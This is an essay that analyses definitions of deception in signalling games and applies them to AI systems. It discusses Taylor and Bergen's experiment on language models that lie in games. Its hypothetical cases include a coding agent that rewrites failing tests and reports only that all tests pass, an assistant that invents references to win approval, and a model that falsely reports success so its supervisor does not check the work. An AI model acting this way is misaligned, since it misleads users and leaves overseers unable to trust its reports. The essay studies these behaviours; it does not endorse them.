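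When an amphibious female sends "land", she misleads the male and gets 4. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water and she would have got 0, so she has benefited by Skyrms's baseline. But she could have sent "neutral", which misleads nobody, and got 12. Her payoff from "land" is also below her average of 4.5 across the three signals. In the standard model of natural selection that Skyrms uses, a signal becomes more common only if its payoff is above average, so amphibious females would send "land" less and less. The benefit relative to Skyrms's baseline therefore does not help sustain the signal, and Fallis and Lewis conclude that it could be a mere accident that the females send it.

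They also compare whole strategies. The mixture of signals earns a female 8.3 on average over both types, always revealing her type earns 6, and always sending "neutral" earns 12. Whether the mixture counts as a gain therefore depends on the strategy it replaces. Females would gain by switching to it from always revealing their type, but lose by switching from always sending "neutral".

Skyrms's baseline can also be too strict. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, an amphibious female has only two signals. The signal that terrestrial females use misleads the male and earns her 5, while the other earns her 2. She would get 10 if the male knew her type, so on Skyrms's baseline she has not benefited from misleading him. Yet the misleading signal is the best she can send, and selection makes it more common. Skyrms also requires that the receiver do worse than he would with full knowledge.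 Fallis and Lewis reject this requirement too, partly because it excludes lies told for the listener's own good and partly because the receiver's loss does not help explain why the signaler sends the signal.

Many methods of reinforcement learning resemble this model of selection. The system produces several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the average more likely. Suppose the shopping assistant gives honest, vague and boldly false answers equally often, and their average scores are 0, 4 and 5 respectively. The overall average is 3, so both the vague and the false answers become more common. Once the honest answers have almost disappeared, the average is between 4 and 5, and the vague answers start to decline too. The baseline here is the system's own usual behaviour, which changes during training, so none of the three fixed comparisons captures it.

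### Errors that happen to pay

Chen and colleagues give two accounts of how hallucination relates to gain. When they introduce their definition, they write that a hallucinating system gains no explicit utility from what the receiver does. Later they allow that it may gain something as a by-product. The second account is better, since a made-up answer can please people. But it makes the distinction between hallucination and deception depend entirely on their three markers of strategy: whether the signal becomes more likely as the system gains more from it, whether it recurs, and whether it affects the receiver.

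In a hypothetical case, developers train a research assistant for students on approval ratings. When it cannot find a source, it sometimes invents a reference. Students approve of 60 per cent of the answers with an invented reference and 40 per cent of those in which the assistant admits that it found nothing. An experiment could establish the reference's causal effect on approval by showing students the same answers with and without it. But the reference would impress them just as much if it came from a model that had never been trained on approval. Recurrence is not much help either, since a model with no access to a library might invent a reference every time simply because its training data contained many answers that ended with one.

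To test for the first marker, the developers could give some students a tool that checks references and see whether the assistant invents fewer when it has information that the student is using the tool. If it does, the inventions depend on whether they will work, which is hard to explain by ignorance alone. If it doesn't, the ratings may have rewarded references in general, most of them real, and the inventions may be a side effect of a usually harmless habit of giving references. To test this, the developers could train one copy of the model with raters who check references and another with raters who don't. If only the second copy keeps inventing references, the approval that false references receive is part of the explanation.

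Bullshit is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues count it as deception if it reliably benefits the signaler, but their misalignment condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's. If the model is indifferent to the truth and has no belief about whether the reference exists, it is unclear what to compare the student's belief with. A system can therefore show all three markers without clearly meeting the definition they are meant to support.

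By contrast, a coding agent that alters tests has an obvious gain but no obvious receiver. The agent's developers reward it when an automatic grader reports that the code passes. The agent cannot fix the code, so it rewrites the tests until they pass, and the grader gives it the reward. If it does this only when it cannot fix the code, and does it again in similar tasks, it shows the first two markers. Chen and colleagues say that this kind of reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in how its developers score it, can give rise to deception because the grader acts as the receiver. They distinguish hacking, which concerns the strategy, from deception, which concerns manipulating beliefs.

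That distinction matters if a programmer also reads the agent's report. If the agent openly reports that it rewrote the tests, the grader still gives the reward, but the programmer is not misled. If the agent reports only that all the tests pass, the programmer may release faulty code. The grader gives the same reward in both cases, so the programmer's false belief has not brought the agent any additional reward. Calling the second report deceptive towards the programmer would require a further gain, such as the programmer's approval or continued use of the agent.

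A grader's scores can also diverge in milder ways from the judgments of the person it stands in for. Kenton and colleagues mention a system that researchers trained to summarise text, using a model of human preferences as the grader. After enough training, its summaries got high scores from the grader and low ones from people. The system gained reward by learning to satisfy the grader, without deceiving the people who read its summaries.

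### An experiment on whether deception follows the payoff

Taylor and Bergen tested something close to the first marker. They had 18 language models play simple games with messages, without telling them to deceive. In the main condition, the game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins at the other's expense. The model chose option A or B, then wrote a free message to the other player, who would choose next. A lie could earn the model points if the other player believed it. The researchers counted how often the message stated the opposite of the model's choice.

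Three other conditions removed that advantage. In a game called Nihilism, every outcome was worth zero to both players. In Stag Hunt, both players could get their best result by choosing the same option. In a modified version of Matching Pennies, the other player chose before the model wrote its message, so the message could not influence that choice. A final condition kept the original game but added a reminder that lying is morally wrong. Each model played each condition 144 times, with the options and instructions in varying order. A person who did not know the condition and a language model that was not in the experiment each classified every message, and a second person settled disagreements.

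All 18 models misrepresented their choice in at least some conditions. Eleven did so significantly more in Matching Pennies than in Nihilism, and eleven did so more when their message came before the other player's choice than when it came after. Only four did so more in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt. After Taylor and Bergen corrected for multiple comparisons, the effect of the payoffs remained only in those four: Claude Opus 3, Gemma 3 12B, Magistral Small and Qwen 3 30B Thinking. The moral reminder reduced misrepresentation in eight models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misrepresenting its choice entirely, while Llama 3 70B continued to do so at a fairly high rate.

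Changing the order of play gives the most informative comparison because it changes how useful the message is while keeping the payoffs the same. If the false messages were random errors, they should be equally common in both orders. Stag Hunt is a less clear comparison than intended. In 244 trials, a model said it would choose the cooperative option, A, and then chose the safer option, B. In 66 trials, it said B and then chose A. A false promise to cooperate can protect a player who doubts that the other will cooperate, so the model may have gained from false messages in Stag Hunt too.

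Models that did better on two reasoning tests also adjusted more to the payoffs. The difference between a model's rates in Matching Pennies and Nihilism correlated with its scores on the two tests at 0.57 and 0.53. Taylor and Bergen point out that this does not show that reasoning causes deception, since models trained to reason tend to have had more training overall. They add that the models may have been imitating how people in their training data play such games.

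Taylor and Bergen count a false message as benefiting a model if it would help the model follow its prompt, assuming that the other player believed it and responded rationally. This gain is only potential, because they did not measure whether the messages misled anybody. The points have value only because the prompt describes a game in which players earn them. The models gained nothing in any condition if gain is measured by training reward. The experiment gives good evidence that some models' false statements vary with what those statements could achieve within a task, but it does not show that the models gained anything for themselves.

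### Deception that does not benefit the deceiver

Some philosophers think a definition of deception should not require a benefit. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, agree that a definition has to separate deception from error, but they argue that it can do so without mentioning anyone's gains or losses. People often lie to their own disadvantage. They may want to help the listener, as in an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which a noticeable share of participants told lies that left them slightly worse off and helped someone else a lot. They may also lie out of spite, for instance by spreading a damaging rumour that makes them look bad too.

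Artiga and Paternotte found no real case of an animal that harms itself by deceiving others, so they imagined one. Some members of a species develop the ability to detect a predator that the others rarely notice. They warn the group with an existing alarm call for a different predator. The group flees in a way suited to the wrong predator, but this is still better than staying put. The call misinforms the others but helps them, and it makes the caller easier for the predator to find. Artiga and Paternotte call this altruistic deception.

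Fallis and Lewis reply that the caller does benefit in evolutionary terms. If the animals it saves are its relatives, they carry many of the same genes, and those genes spread, a process biologists call kin selection. As Birch (2019) explains in *Altruistic Deception*, this reply works only if an animal's payoff includes its effects on relatives. If the payoff is only the animal's own survival and reproduction, a benefit requirement rules out altruistic deception by definition. Including effects on relatives makes altruistic deception possible, but it is difficult to calculate that payoff in signalling games without counting anything twice. Fallis and Lewis also admit that some human lies may bring the liar no benefit, and that their framework may not be able to capture these.

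The reply is harder to adapt to AI. Suppose the fitness assistant gains nothing from exaggerating a beginner's progress, but its developers programmed it to exaggerate to encourage people. Kenton and colleagues would have to call this an error, which is strange when the assistant is doing what its developers designed it to do. An AI system has no relatives who could benefit. Pleasing users may help the assistant stay in use, but if such remote, indirect benefits count, the gain condition excludes almost nothing.

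Artiga and Paternotte replace benefit with function, which they define as the effect that explains why something exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. For tools and deliberate actions, the explanation is usually somebody's intention, and for inherited traits it is natural selection. Something is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or prevent them from acquiring information, and it succeeds. The exaggerating fitness assistant meets this definition because its developers built that behaviour to misinform beginners.

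A low-ranking male monkey gives the alarm call for a leopard, though there is none, when a strange male tries to join his group. The other monkeys run up the trees and the newcomer stays away. If he gives the call because it has this effect, it is deception whether we define deception by benefit or by function. Now suppose he mistakes a bush for a leopard while the newcomer happens to be approaching. The call still benefits him and misinforms the others, so it meets Searcy and Nowicki's definition. On Artiga and Paternotte's functional account it is an error, because alarm calls exist to inform others about predators and he had no intention to mislead. Error is the more natural classification here, and also for an invented reference that impresses a student by luck.

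Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, defends the similar view that a thing is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. On this view, deception can be unintended, but it is never an accident or a mistake. Krstić also uses the view to explain how people can deceive themselves, which they may do without gaining anything. A possible example in animals is a crayfish with large claws and little muscle that escalates a fight as if it were strong and risks serious injury. Krstić leaves open whether this is self-deception, but thinks a definition should at least allow the question.

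### Birch's strategic exploitation

Birch finds Artiga and Paternotte's account too broad on at least one reading. Imagine a household detector that makes the same sound for smoke and for carbon monoxide. When there is carbon monoxide, the sound also raises people's credence that there is a fire. Skyrms's measure counts any increase in the probability of a false state as misinformation, and if Artiga and Paternotte adopted that measure, they might have to call the detector deceptive. They leave the choice of measure open, so they could avoid this by choosing another. Birch avoids it by asking why the receiver responds. A signal S, sent in state X, is deceptive on Birch's definition if:

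- (a) S leads the receiver to do something, B.
- (b) The receiver does B not because B is beneficial in X, but because B is beneficial in some other state and S raises the probability of that state.
- (c) The signaler sends S in X as part of a strategy, which means a pattern that it can pass on and not a one-off.
- (d) Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that come from receivers doing B in X.

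Leaving the house is a good response to both smoke and carbon monoxide, so the detector fails condition (b). The monkey's false alarm meets condition (b), since monkeys run up trees when they hear the call only because this protects them from leopards. Condition (d) does not specify who receives the payoffs, so it allows deception that helps the receiver.

Birch has a real candidate, the pied babbler, a bird of southern Africa that lives in family groups. Adults give a "purr call" when they feed their young. By the age of 14 days, nestlings associate the call with food and are more likely to beg in response to it when they are hungry. Researchers found that nestlings learned faster if recordings of the call accompanied each feeding. Once the young have left the nest, adults also give the call just after an alarm, when they have no food, and the young move toward them and away from the predator.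 The young come because they associate the call with food, not because they have learned how to escape, so the adults are exploiting a response that developed for another situation. Birch is confident that this deception is cooperative but not that it is altruistic, since nobody has established that it leaves the adults worse off over their lifetimes.

On this definition, the shopping assistant's message can be deceptive without anyone deciding what the assistant's utility is. Customers buy phones that they think have good batteries because this is a good policy when the batteries really are good, and the message exploits that policy. Whether the message is deceptive then depends on whether training kept it because customers bought the phone or for some other reason. Developers can often investigate this by examining the assistant's history.

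### Can training give an output the function of misleading?

Training is probably similar enough to natural selection to give a model's answers a function. If human raters reward false answers because they believe them, and training then makes such answers more common, the model produces them partly because they mislead people. The same kind of explanation gives the firefly's flash its function. A misconception that a model picked up from its training data is different, because the model would repeat it even if no reader had ever believed it. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, it would be an error unless someone later chose or rewarded it for its misleading effect.

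A function can also arise after training. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal. They call this a collective error, because the misleading effect did not cause the change to spread. Similarly, if a faulty software update made the shopping assistant overstate every phone's battery life, the false statements would at first be an error, even if they increased sales. But if the shop discovered the fault and left it in place because sales had risen, the false statements would continue because they misled customers. On the function-based account, the same messages would now be deceptive.

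Functional definitions of deception also face the objection that deception and detection are in an arms race, so no deceptive trait lasts long enough to acquire a function. The reply is that a function depends on what has maintained a trait recently, so even an unstable trait can have one. This reply suits AI systems, which can undergo a lot of selection in a few days of training.

A function-based account is harder to apply in new situations. Taylor and Bergen think it unlikely that the models had met their exact combination of game and messages during training. If they are right, training could not have selected those particular false messages. It might have selected a more general habit, such as saying whatever helps to complete the task. But most statements that help complete a task are true, and the habit's function might be to complete tasks, with false statements as an occasional means.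 Artiga and Paternotte allow a single lie to have the function of misleading if the speaker intended it to mislead. For a false message with no history of its own, a function-based account therefore requires either a sufficiently specific trained habit or an intention.

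## The rationality condition: how the receiver must respond

A signaler can gain from a receiver with a misaligned belief even if the belief doesn't contribute to the gain. Suppose the shopping assistant reopens its window every time the customer closes it. Her credence that the battery will last is 0.5, so buying the phone has an expected value of −10, but after the twentieth interruption she buys it to make the window go away. The assistant earns its 10, and her credence is well above the assistant's 0.1, so the gain and misalignment conditions both hold. But the assistant got her to buy the phone by wearing her down rather than by deceiving her.

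The rationality condition is meant to exclude purchases like this one, since buying is not a sensible response to a credence of 0.5. It requires that the signal lead to a belief, that the belief make an action sensible, and that this action benefit the signaler. Without it, the definition would cover almost any way of getting people to do something while they happen to be wrong about something.

The wording doesn't quite guarantee that the belief causes the action, only that the two fit. A customer with a credence of 0.8 might buy the phone only because her brother told her to. To find out whether her belief mattered, we would have to change only that belief and see whether she still buys the phone. The explanation after the definition in *AI Deception* is stricter, since it refers to beliefs "that alter receiver actions in favor of the signaler".

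### Deception and manipulation

Pestering someone into a purchase is closer to what Kenton and colleagues call manipulation, which bypasses a person's deliberation, puts her into a faulty mental state or pressures her. An agent might flatter her, make her feel guilty, suggest that her friends would disapprove, or play on her fears. It might also make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on its advice.

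The rationality condition excludes fewer of these tactics than one might expect. Giving in to a threat can be rational. The lonely user may be right to believe his chatbot's threat to stop talking to him, and then only the misalignment condition keeps the threat from counting as deception. If the chatbot is bluffing, all three conditions can hold. They can also hold when an agent makes someone doubt her own sound judgment, since it is rational for a person who thinks she can't trust herself to take advice. The rationality condition mainly excludes cases where the agent has bypassed the person's deliberation.

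It is not clear what bypassing means. Kenton and colleagues mention graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which arguably influence smokers without going through their reasoning but aren't obviously manipulative. Their definition covers these portrayals, and perhaps also stories that play on the emotions and jokes that rely on a briefly false belief. They admit that this breadth is a drawback, but would rather know about such behaviour even when it helps the person.

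The rationality condition also applies only to the step from belief to action, not to how the receiver formed the belief. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen thinks the company has manipulated them but not deceived them, because the colour does not express a proposition, even implicitly, and so cannot be false. If the colour counts as a signal, the 2025 definition classifies the case as deception. The customers' belief differs from the company's, and the company profits when they buy the pills. The purchase meets the rationality condition because it is sensible to buy the pills they think are stronger, even though they reasoned badly in forming that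 belief.

Cohen argues more broadly that deception and manipulation overlap but neither includes the other. For example, a daughter may see that her mother is using guilt to influence her and still give in. Radim Bělohrad has argued that all manipulation is deceptive because manipulators hide their intentions. Cohen replies that open-label placebos can help patients even when doctors have told them what the pills are. The 2025 definition supports Cohen here, since a person who sees exactly what is going on has no misaligned belief.

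Others distinguish more sharply between manipulation, which compromises the victim's reasoning, and deception, which gives her misleading evidence that justifies a false belief, and hold that neither is a form of the other. On this view, a person can intentionally cause a false belief without deceiving anyone, and philosophers have used this against the traditional definition of deception. Krstić (2024) rejects the argument in *Manipulation, Deception, the Victim's Reasoning and Her Evidence*. Krstić and Chantelle Saville (2019) had argued that deception under uncertainty is covert manipulation, and that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning without interfering with it.

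Cases that involve both deception and manipulation are easy to find. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the customer that only two phones are left and the offer ends in five minutes. It has given her misleading evidence and also rushed her so that she doesn't stop to read the reviews. There seems little point in classifying this as only one or the other. The rationality condition doesn't require it, because a message can interfere with someone's thinking and still leave her with a belief that she then acts on sensibly.

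### Three models of a customer

The definition requires the receiver's action to be rational under "some bounded rationality or decision model" but does not specify one, and the choice of model can change whether a case counts as deception.

In one model, the customer maximises expected utility, as she has so far. She buys the phone if her credence that the battery will last is above 0.6, because buying then has a higher expected utility than not buying, which gives her 0.

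Another model uses what economists call a logit choice rule, under which the customer usually picks better options but sometimes picks worse ones. Each option has a weight that doubles with every extra 10 of expected value, and she chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Not buying has a weight of 1. At a credence of 0.5, buying has an expected value of −10 and a weight of 1/2, so she buys a third of the time. At 0.8, it has an expected value of 20 and a weight of 4, so she buys 80 per cent of the time.

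A customer may also choose without comparing everything on sale. She looks at phones in the order the shop shows them and takes the first that is good enough, with an expected value of at least 10. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. She rejects the phone at a credence of 0.5 and accepts it at 0.8.

Suppose the shop also sells a rival phone with the same payoffs, and the customer has a credence of 0.9 that its battery will last. The rival has an expected value of 30 and a weight of 8. The shop shows the assistant's phone first. The table gives the chance that each customer buys the assistant's phone before and after the message raises her credence in that phone's battery from 0.5 to 0.8.

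| Decision model | Only the assistant's phone on sale | Rival phone also on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Chooses noisily | 33% → 80% | 5% → 31% |
| Takes the first good-enough option | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |

Suppose a customer buys the assistant's phone when the rival is also for sale. If we judge her by expected utility, she made a mistake, because the rival was worth 10 more to her. The rationality condition fails, so the message was not deceptive. If we judge her as a satisficer, she acted rationally and the message was deceptive. The verdict changes even though the message, her belief and her purchase are the same.

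The noisy model is more useful for measuring how much the message changed her behaviour than for giving a yes or no answer, because it doesn't specify how likely an action must be to count as rational. With the rival on sale, the message raises the assistant's expected earnings from about 0.5 to about 3.1, entirely by changing her belief.

### The emptiness objection

If we can choose the model after seeing what the receiver did, almost any action counts as rational and the condition excludes almost nothing. The customer who bought the phone to close the window could be a maximiser who values peace and quiet at more than 10. She could also be a noisy chooser, who would buy a third of the time at a credence of 0.5, or a satisficer who wanted any phone that was in stock. If nobody asked for her credence, we could also fit her belief to the purchase by inferring that her credence was above 0.6.

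This objection to the wording is sound. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming full rationality, as they think game-theoretic definitions do, but they could have allowed for imperfect reasoners and still required researchers to state in advance how the receiver makes decisions.

The shop could learn how the chance of battery failure affects what customers buy by offering them phones whose chance of failure they already know and recording their purchases. It could then ask a customer how likely she thinks battery failure is, before and after the assistant's message, and check which answer better predicts what she does. The rationality condition could then fail, as it should for the customer who only wanted to close the window. Taylor and Bergen fixed a model of the receiver in advance by assuming a trusting, rational opponent, although a suspicious one might have responded differently.

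The objection applies less to Searcy and Nowicki's requirement that the response be "appropriate if Y means X". A biologist can establish that fleeing is appropriate when a predator is near without knowing how a bird chooses between its options.

### Graders, other models and receivers who do nothing

The emptiness objection is most serious when the receiver is a simple program. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI agent learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. They treat the scoring system as the receiver, but it only adds up points and cannot respond in any other way. We could call the score a rational response to the system's "belief" that the boat was racing well, but we would learn nothing that we didn't already know from the scoring rule.

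A grader that runs tests on code is a better candidate, because a pass is supposed to mean that the code works. Its designers made it reward passes because working code deserves a reward. The reward is appropriate if a pass means that the code works, just as fleeing is appropriate if an alarm call means a predator. Some researchers would also say the grader believes that the code works if it acts as it would after observing that the code works. Even so, the grader only applies a rule that its designers reasoned out.

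When the receiver is a language model, researchers can investigate its decisions more thoroughly than a person's. They can send it thousands of slight variations of a message and observe how it responds. They can also check whether the message affects its decisions through something like a belief. Suppose model A tells model B that a supplier is reliable, and B places an order. If B has formed a belief about the supplier, its answers to related questions, such as whether it would be safe to pay in advance, should change too. But A's message might contain a string of text that makes B place the order and changes none of those answers. A would then have hijacked B without deceiving it, much as a manipulator might bypass a person's deliberation.

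The definition also requires the receiver to act. Suppose a customer believes the assistant and tries to buy the phone, but her bank declines the card. On the usual definition, the assistant deceived her as soon as she believed it. The 2025 definition gives the same result if her attempt counts as an action with a potential gain. That seems right, since the bank's decision has no bearing on whether the assistant deceived her. A customer who believes the message but never thinks of buying is harder to cover. We could ask what she would do if she were choosing a phone, but then nearly any misaligned belief could qualify, because there is usually some situation in which acting on it would help the signaler.

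Sometimes the signaler gains because the receiver does nothing. If a model falsely reports that a task went well, its supervisor may decide not to check the work. The definition has to count that decision as an action, or it would exclude some of the deception that matters most to people who oversee AI systems.

### Customers who expect dishonesty

So far, the customer has not asked how often assistants mislead people. A wary customer does, and she adjusts her beliefs accordingly.

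Suppose half of all phones have a battery that will last, and every assistant knows which ones. Honest assistants tell the truth, while dishonest ones always say the battery will last. Let d be the share of dishonest assistants. A customer who knows d but can't tell the assistants apart hears "it will last" about all the good phones and a share d of the bad ones. When she hears it, her credence that the battery will last should therefore be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5d), which equals 1 / (1 + d). If an assistant says the battery will fail, she knows the assistant is telling the truth.

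She buys if her credence is above 0.6, which requires d to be below two thirds. This policy is then worth an average of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5d × 60, or 20 − 30d, per conversation. Ignoring the assistants is worth 0, because she would not buy at a credence of 0.5.

| Share of dishonest assistants | Her credence after "it will last" | Does she buy? | Average value of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | Yes | 20 |
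| 25% | 0.80 | Yes | 12.5 |
| 50% | 0.67 | Yes | 5 |
| 80% | 0.56 | No | 0 |
| 100% | 0.50 | No | 0 |

When a quarter of the assistants are dishonest, she has a credence of 0.8 after 62.5 per cent of conversations and 0 after the rest. Her average credence is 0.5, which equals the share of good phones, so the messages do not shift her beliefs in the wrong direction on average. A customer who believed every assistant would have an average credence of 0.625, which is too high.

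But a wary customer can still be misled about the particular phone she buys. If the battery is bad and the assistant is dishonest, her credence still rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and she buys a phone that costs her 60. Her caution only limits how far a false message can shift her belief. It also depends on knowing d, which can change suddenly if a company updates every copy of its assistant at once.

Her caution affects honest assistants too. Suppose half of the assistants are dishonest, and an honest one tells her, correctly, that a battery will last. The assistant is certain, but her credence rises only to 0.67. She buys the phone, which is rational at that credence, and the assistant earns 10. Her belief still differs from the assistant's, so this honest message counts as deceptive under a literal reading of the three conditions. To avoid that result, the misalignment condition would have to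 require that the message move her belief away from the assistant's, whereas this message moved it closer.

### Is a lie still a lie if everyone expects it?

Zack Davis (2020), in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, asks whether deception disappears once receivers allow for it. Davis imagines a firefly exploring a place that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate is certainly there. Then predators begin to copy the flash. The first fireflies to see a predator's flash become certain that it comes from a mate, and their credence in a predator drops from 1/6 to 0.

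If the prey later adapt, a flash raises their credence in a mate to 2/3 and in a predator to 1/3. When a predator flashes, the prey's credence in the truth now doubles, from 1/6 to 1/3. By that measure, the flash is informative and no longer seems misleading. Fallis and Lewis, whom Davis quotes, accept that the predator's signal is then neither misleading nor deceptive, although they agree that it seems deceptive.

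Davis thinks this misses the fact that the predator, whatever word we use for what it does, still benefits from making the signal less accurate for those who rely on it. Davis cites Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who explain a signal's meaning by the part of the game in which the players have a common interest. Mates and their suitors both benefit if the flash means "mate", so that is its meaning, and a predator that sends it is sending a false signal, however often predators do so.

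Readers of the post found another weakness in the argument that expected lies don't mislead. Suppose 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?", and an evil liar says yes. Your credence that the stranger is an evil liar rises from 2 per cent to 2/51, or about 4 per cent, which moves you towards the exact truth. But your credence that the stranger is evil falls from 51 per cent to about 4 per cent. Another reader objected that evil people who act strategically would all lie, so a yes would carry no information. This objection depends on whether everyone who would harm you is also willing to lie.

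Another reply considers how the receiver acts. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way, and the rest point the opposite way. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says it is in the south. The seeker's credence in north improves from 1/4 to 1/3, but the credence in south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so the seeker rationally walks south, directly away from the object.

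This reply seems to show conclusively that a signal shouldn't be judged only by the receiver's credence in the true state. The seeker allowed for hostile witnesses and responded rationally, yet the witness still produced the worst possible result. Similarly, the firefly's credence in a predator has risen, but so has his credence in a mate, and he approaches because of the possible mate. Both signals can count as deceptive under the 2025 definition, because the receivers' main beliefs differ sharply from what the signalers know or, in the firefly's case, from whatever the signaler has in place of knowledge.

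### Misleading signals in a fair arrangement

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez (2019) raises a different worry about wary, rational receivers. Signalers and receivers may agree on a set of signals that suits both, yet some of those signals may still count as deceptive under a functional definition.

Martínez treats the two players as joint designers of a channel that turns states into acts. Distortion is his measure of how badly the channel serves each player. For any outcome, it is the player's best payoff minus the actual payoff, divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A distortion of 0 is ideal and 1 is as bad as possible.

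He applies this to the mating game in which females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. If terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, males meet them on the beach. Females always get 10, so their distortion is 0, while males get 8, 8 and 10 across the three types, an average distortion of 0.133. In another equilibrium, which favours males, terrestrial females send one signal and the other two types send another, so males choose dry land or the water and always get 10. Females then get 2, 2 and 10, an average distortion of 0.533.

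In some compromises between these extremes, neither side could do better without making the other do worse. Martínez picks the midpoint, which uses three signals, one for each place. Terrestrial females send "beach" 70 per cent of the time and "dry land" otherwise. Amphibious females send "beach" 30 per cent of the time and "water" otherwise, and aquatic females always send "water". On average, females get about 7.3 and males about 9.3, halfway between what each would get in the two equilibria.

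Yet some signals in this arrangement are deceptive under Skyrms's definition. A male who receives "beach" has a credence of 0.7 that the female is terrestrial and 0.3 that she is amphibious. If she is amphibious, his credence in her true type has fallen from 0.33 to 0.3. The beach is his best response, with an expected payoff of 8, compared with 7 for dry land and 3 for the water. She gets 10, but would have got 2 if he had known her type. The signal also meets the 2025 conditions if she has a belief about her own type.

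Martínez objects to calling such signals manipulation, but doesn't reject Skyrms's definition. Males can also put pressure on females, by refusing to go to the beach. If females manipulate males in the equilibrium that suits females, the reverse must be true in the equilibrium that suits males. Martínez concludes that we should judge the whole channel, since an individual signal makes sense only as part of it.

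The compromise is not an equilibrium, a difficulty Martínez acknowledges in part. An amphibious female would do better by always sending "beach", so a population that adapts would not stay at the compromise. The argument is stronger for AI systems whose developers design both the signaler and the receiver, because the developers can keep both strategies fixed.

In *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* (2021), Davis accepts that signals belong to a shared code but still wants to call some deceptive. Davis imagines a health agency that advises people not to buy face masks during a shortage, so that doctors can have them. If we look only at how the agency's signals lead to actions, it may simply be choosing the signal with the best results. Davis thinks we should still distinguish signals that help people understand their situation from signals designed to control what they do. One reader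 replied that the agency would also lose credibility, and so some of its influence over what people do next time.

A receiver can be right to heed signals in general even if a particular one is deceptive. The male in Martínez's compromise is right to pay attention, because he gets about 9.3 on average, compared with 6.7 if females sent no signals. The wary customer is also right to listen when a quarter of assistants are dishonest, because listening is worth 12.5 to her. As another reader of Davis's comment pointed out, deceivers depend on the trust that honest signalers have earned. If shops copy whichever assistants sell the most phones, the dishonest ones will spread, since they sell every phone while honest ones sell only the good half. Once more than two thirds of assistants are dishonest, customers stop buying on an assistant's word, and the honest assistants can no longer sell good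 phones either.

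## The misalignment condition: measuring how far a belief is led astray

If an honest assistant is certain that a battery will last and a wary customer's credence reaches only 0.67, their beliefs differ, so the honest message counts as deceptive under a literal reading of the misalignment condition. *AI Deception* provides no measure of the distance between two beliefs and no way to tell whether a signal has widened it. This is easy to fix when there are only two possibilities, such as a battery that lasts or fails, because one number describes the customer's belief and can only move towards the assistant's or away from it. With three or more possibilities, a signal can raise the receiver's credence in both the truth and a falsehood.

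Philosophers who study signalling games have tried several ways to decide whether such a signal misleads. They mostly compare the receiver's belief with the facts, so their measures need some adapting to fit the 2025 definition.

### Skyrms's test

According to Skyrms, a signal misinforms the receiver if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. If the signaler sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense, Skyrms calls it deception.

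Fallis and Lewis apply this test to the mating game with terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females, all equally common. The table repeats the payoffs (hers first, then his) and adds two codes that the females might use. The quoted words are only labels for signals.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach | Simple code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | "not aquatic" | "terrestrial" 7/9, "amphibious" 2/9 |
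| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 | "not aquatic" | "amphibious" 7/9, "terrestrial" 2/9 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | "aquatic" | "aquatic" |

Under the simple code, "not aquatic" moves a male's credences from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), in the order of the table's rows, and he goes to the beach. Suppose the female is amphibious. The signal has raised his credence in a falsehood, that she is terrestrial, from 1/3 to 1/2, so it misinforms him on Skyrms's test. She also gains at his expense, compared with what each would get if he knew her type, so Skyrms counts the signal as deceptive. But the signal has also raised his credence in her true type from 1/3 to 1/2, and he has correctly ruled out that she is aquatic.

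Under the mixed code, an amphibious female sometimes sends the signal that terrestrial females usually send. A male who receives "terrestrial" has credences of (7/9, 2/9, 0). The beach is still his best choice, with an expected payoff of 8 compared with about 7.8 for dry land. If the female is amphibious, his credence in the truth has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9. Skyrms's test gives the same result for this signal as for "not aquatic", even though "not aquatic" raised the male's credence in the truth.

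Fallis and Lewis think Skyrms's test is too broad, and they show that it has strange consequences. Suppose the female is terrestrial, and some evidence moves the male's credences in "terrestrial", "amphibious" and "aquatic" from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). On Skyrms's test, this evidence misinforms him because it raises his credence in "amphibious". Evidence that then moved his credences straight back would also misinform him, because it would raise his credence in "aquatic". So would evidence that instead moved them from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), for the same reason. Yet the two steps from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) together raise his credence in the truth and lower his credence in both falsehoods.

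Their simplest counterexample is a street performer's shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. Your credences go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), exactly as the male's do when he receives "not aquatic". You have learned where the ball isn't, and nobody would say that the empty cup misled you, even though your credence in one wrong location has risen.

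The test also matters for Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms offered a counterexample, a variant of the mating game that has an equilibrium where every signal is deceptive by his test. Fallis and Lewis reply that each signal rules out a false state and makes the male's credences more accurate, so none deceives him.

### Two ways to score a belief

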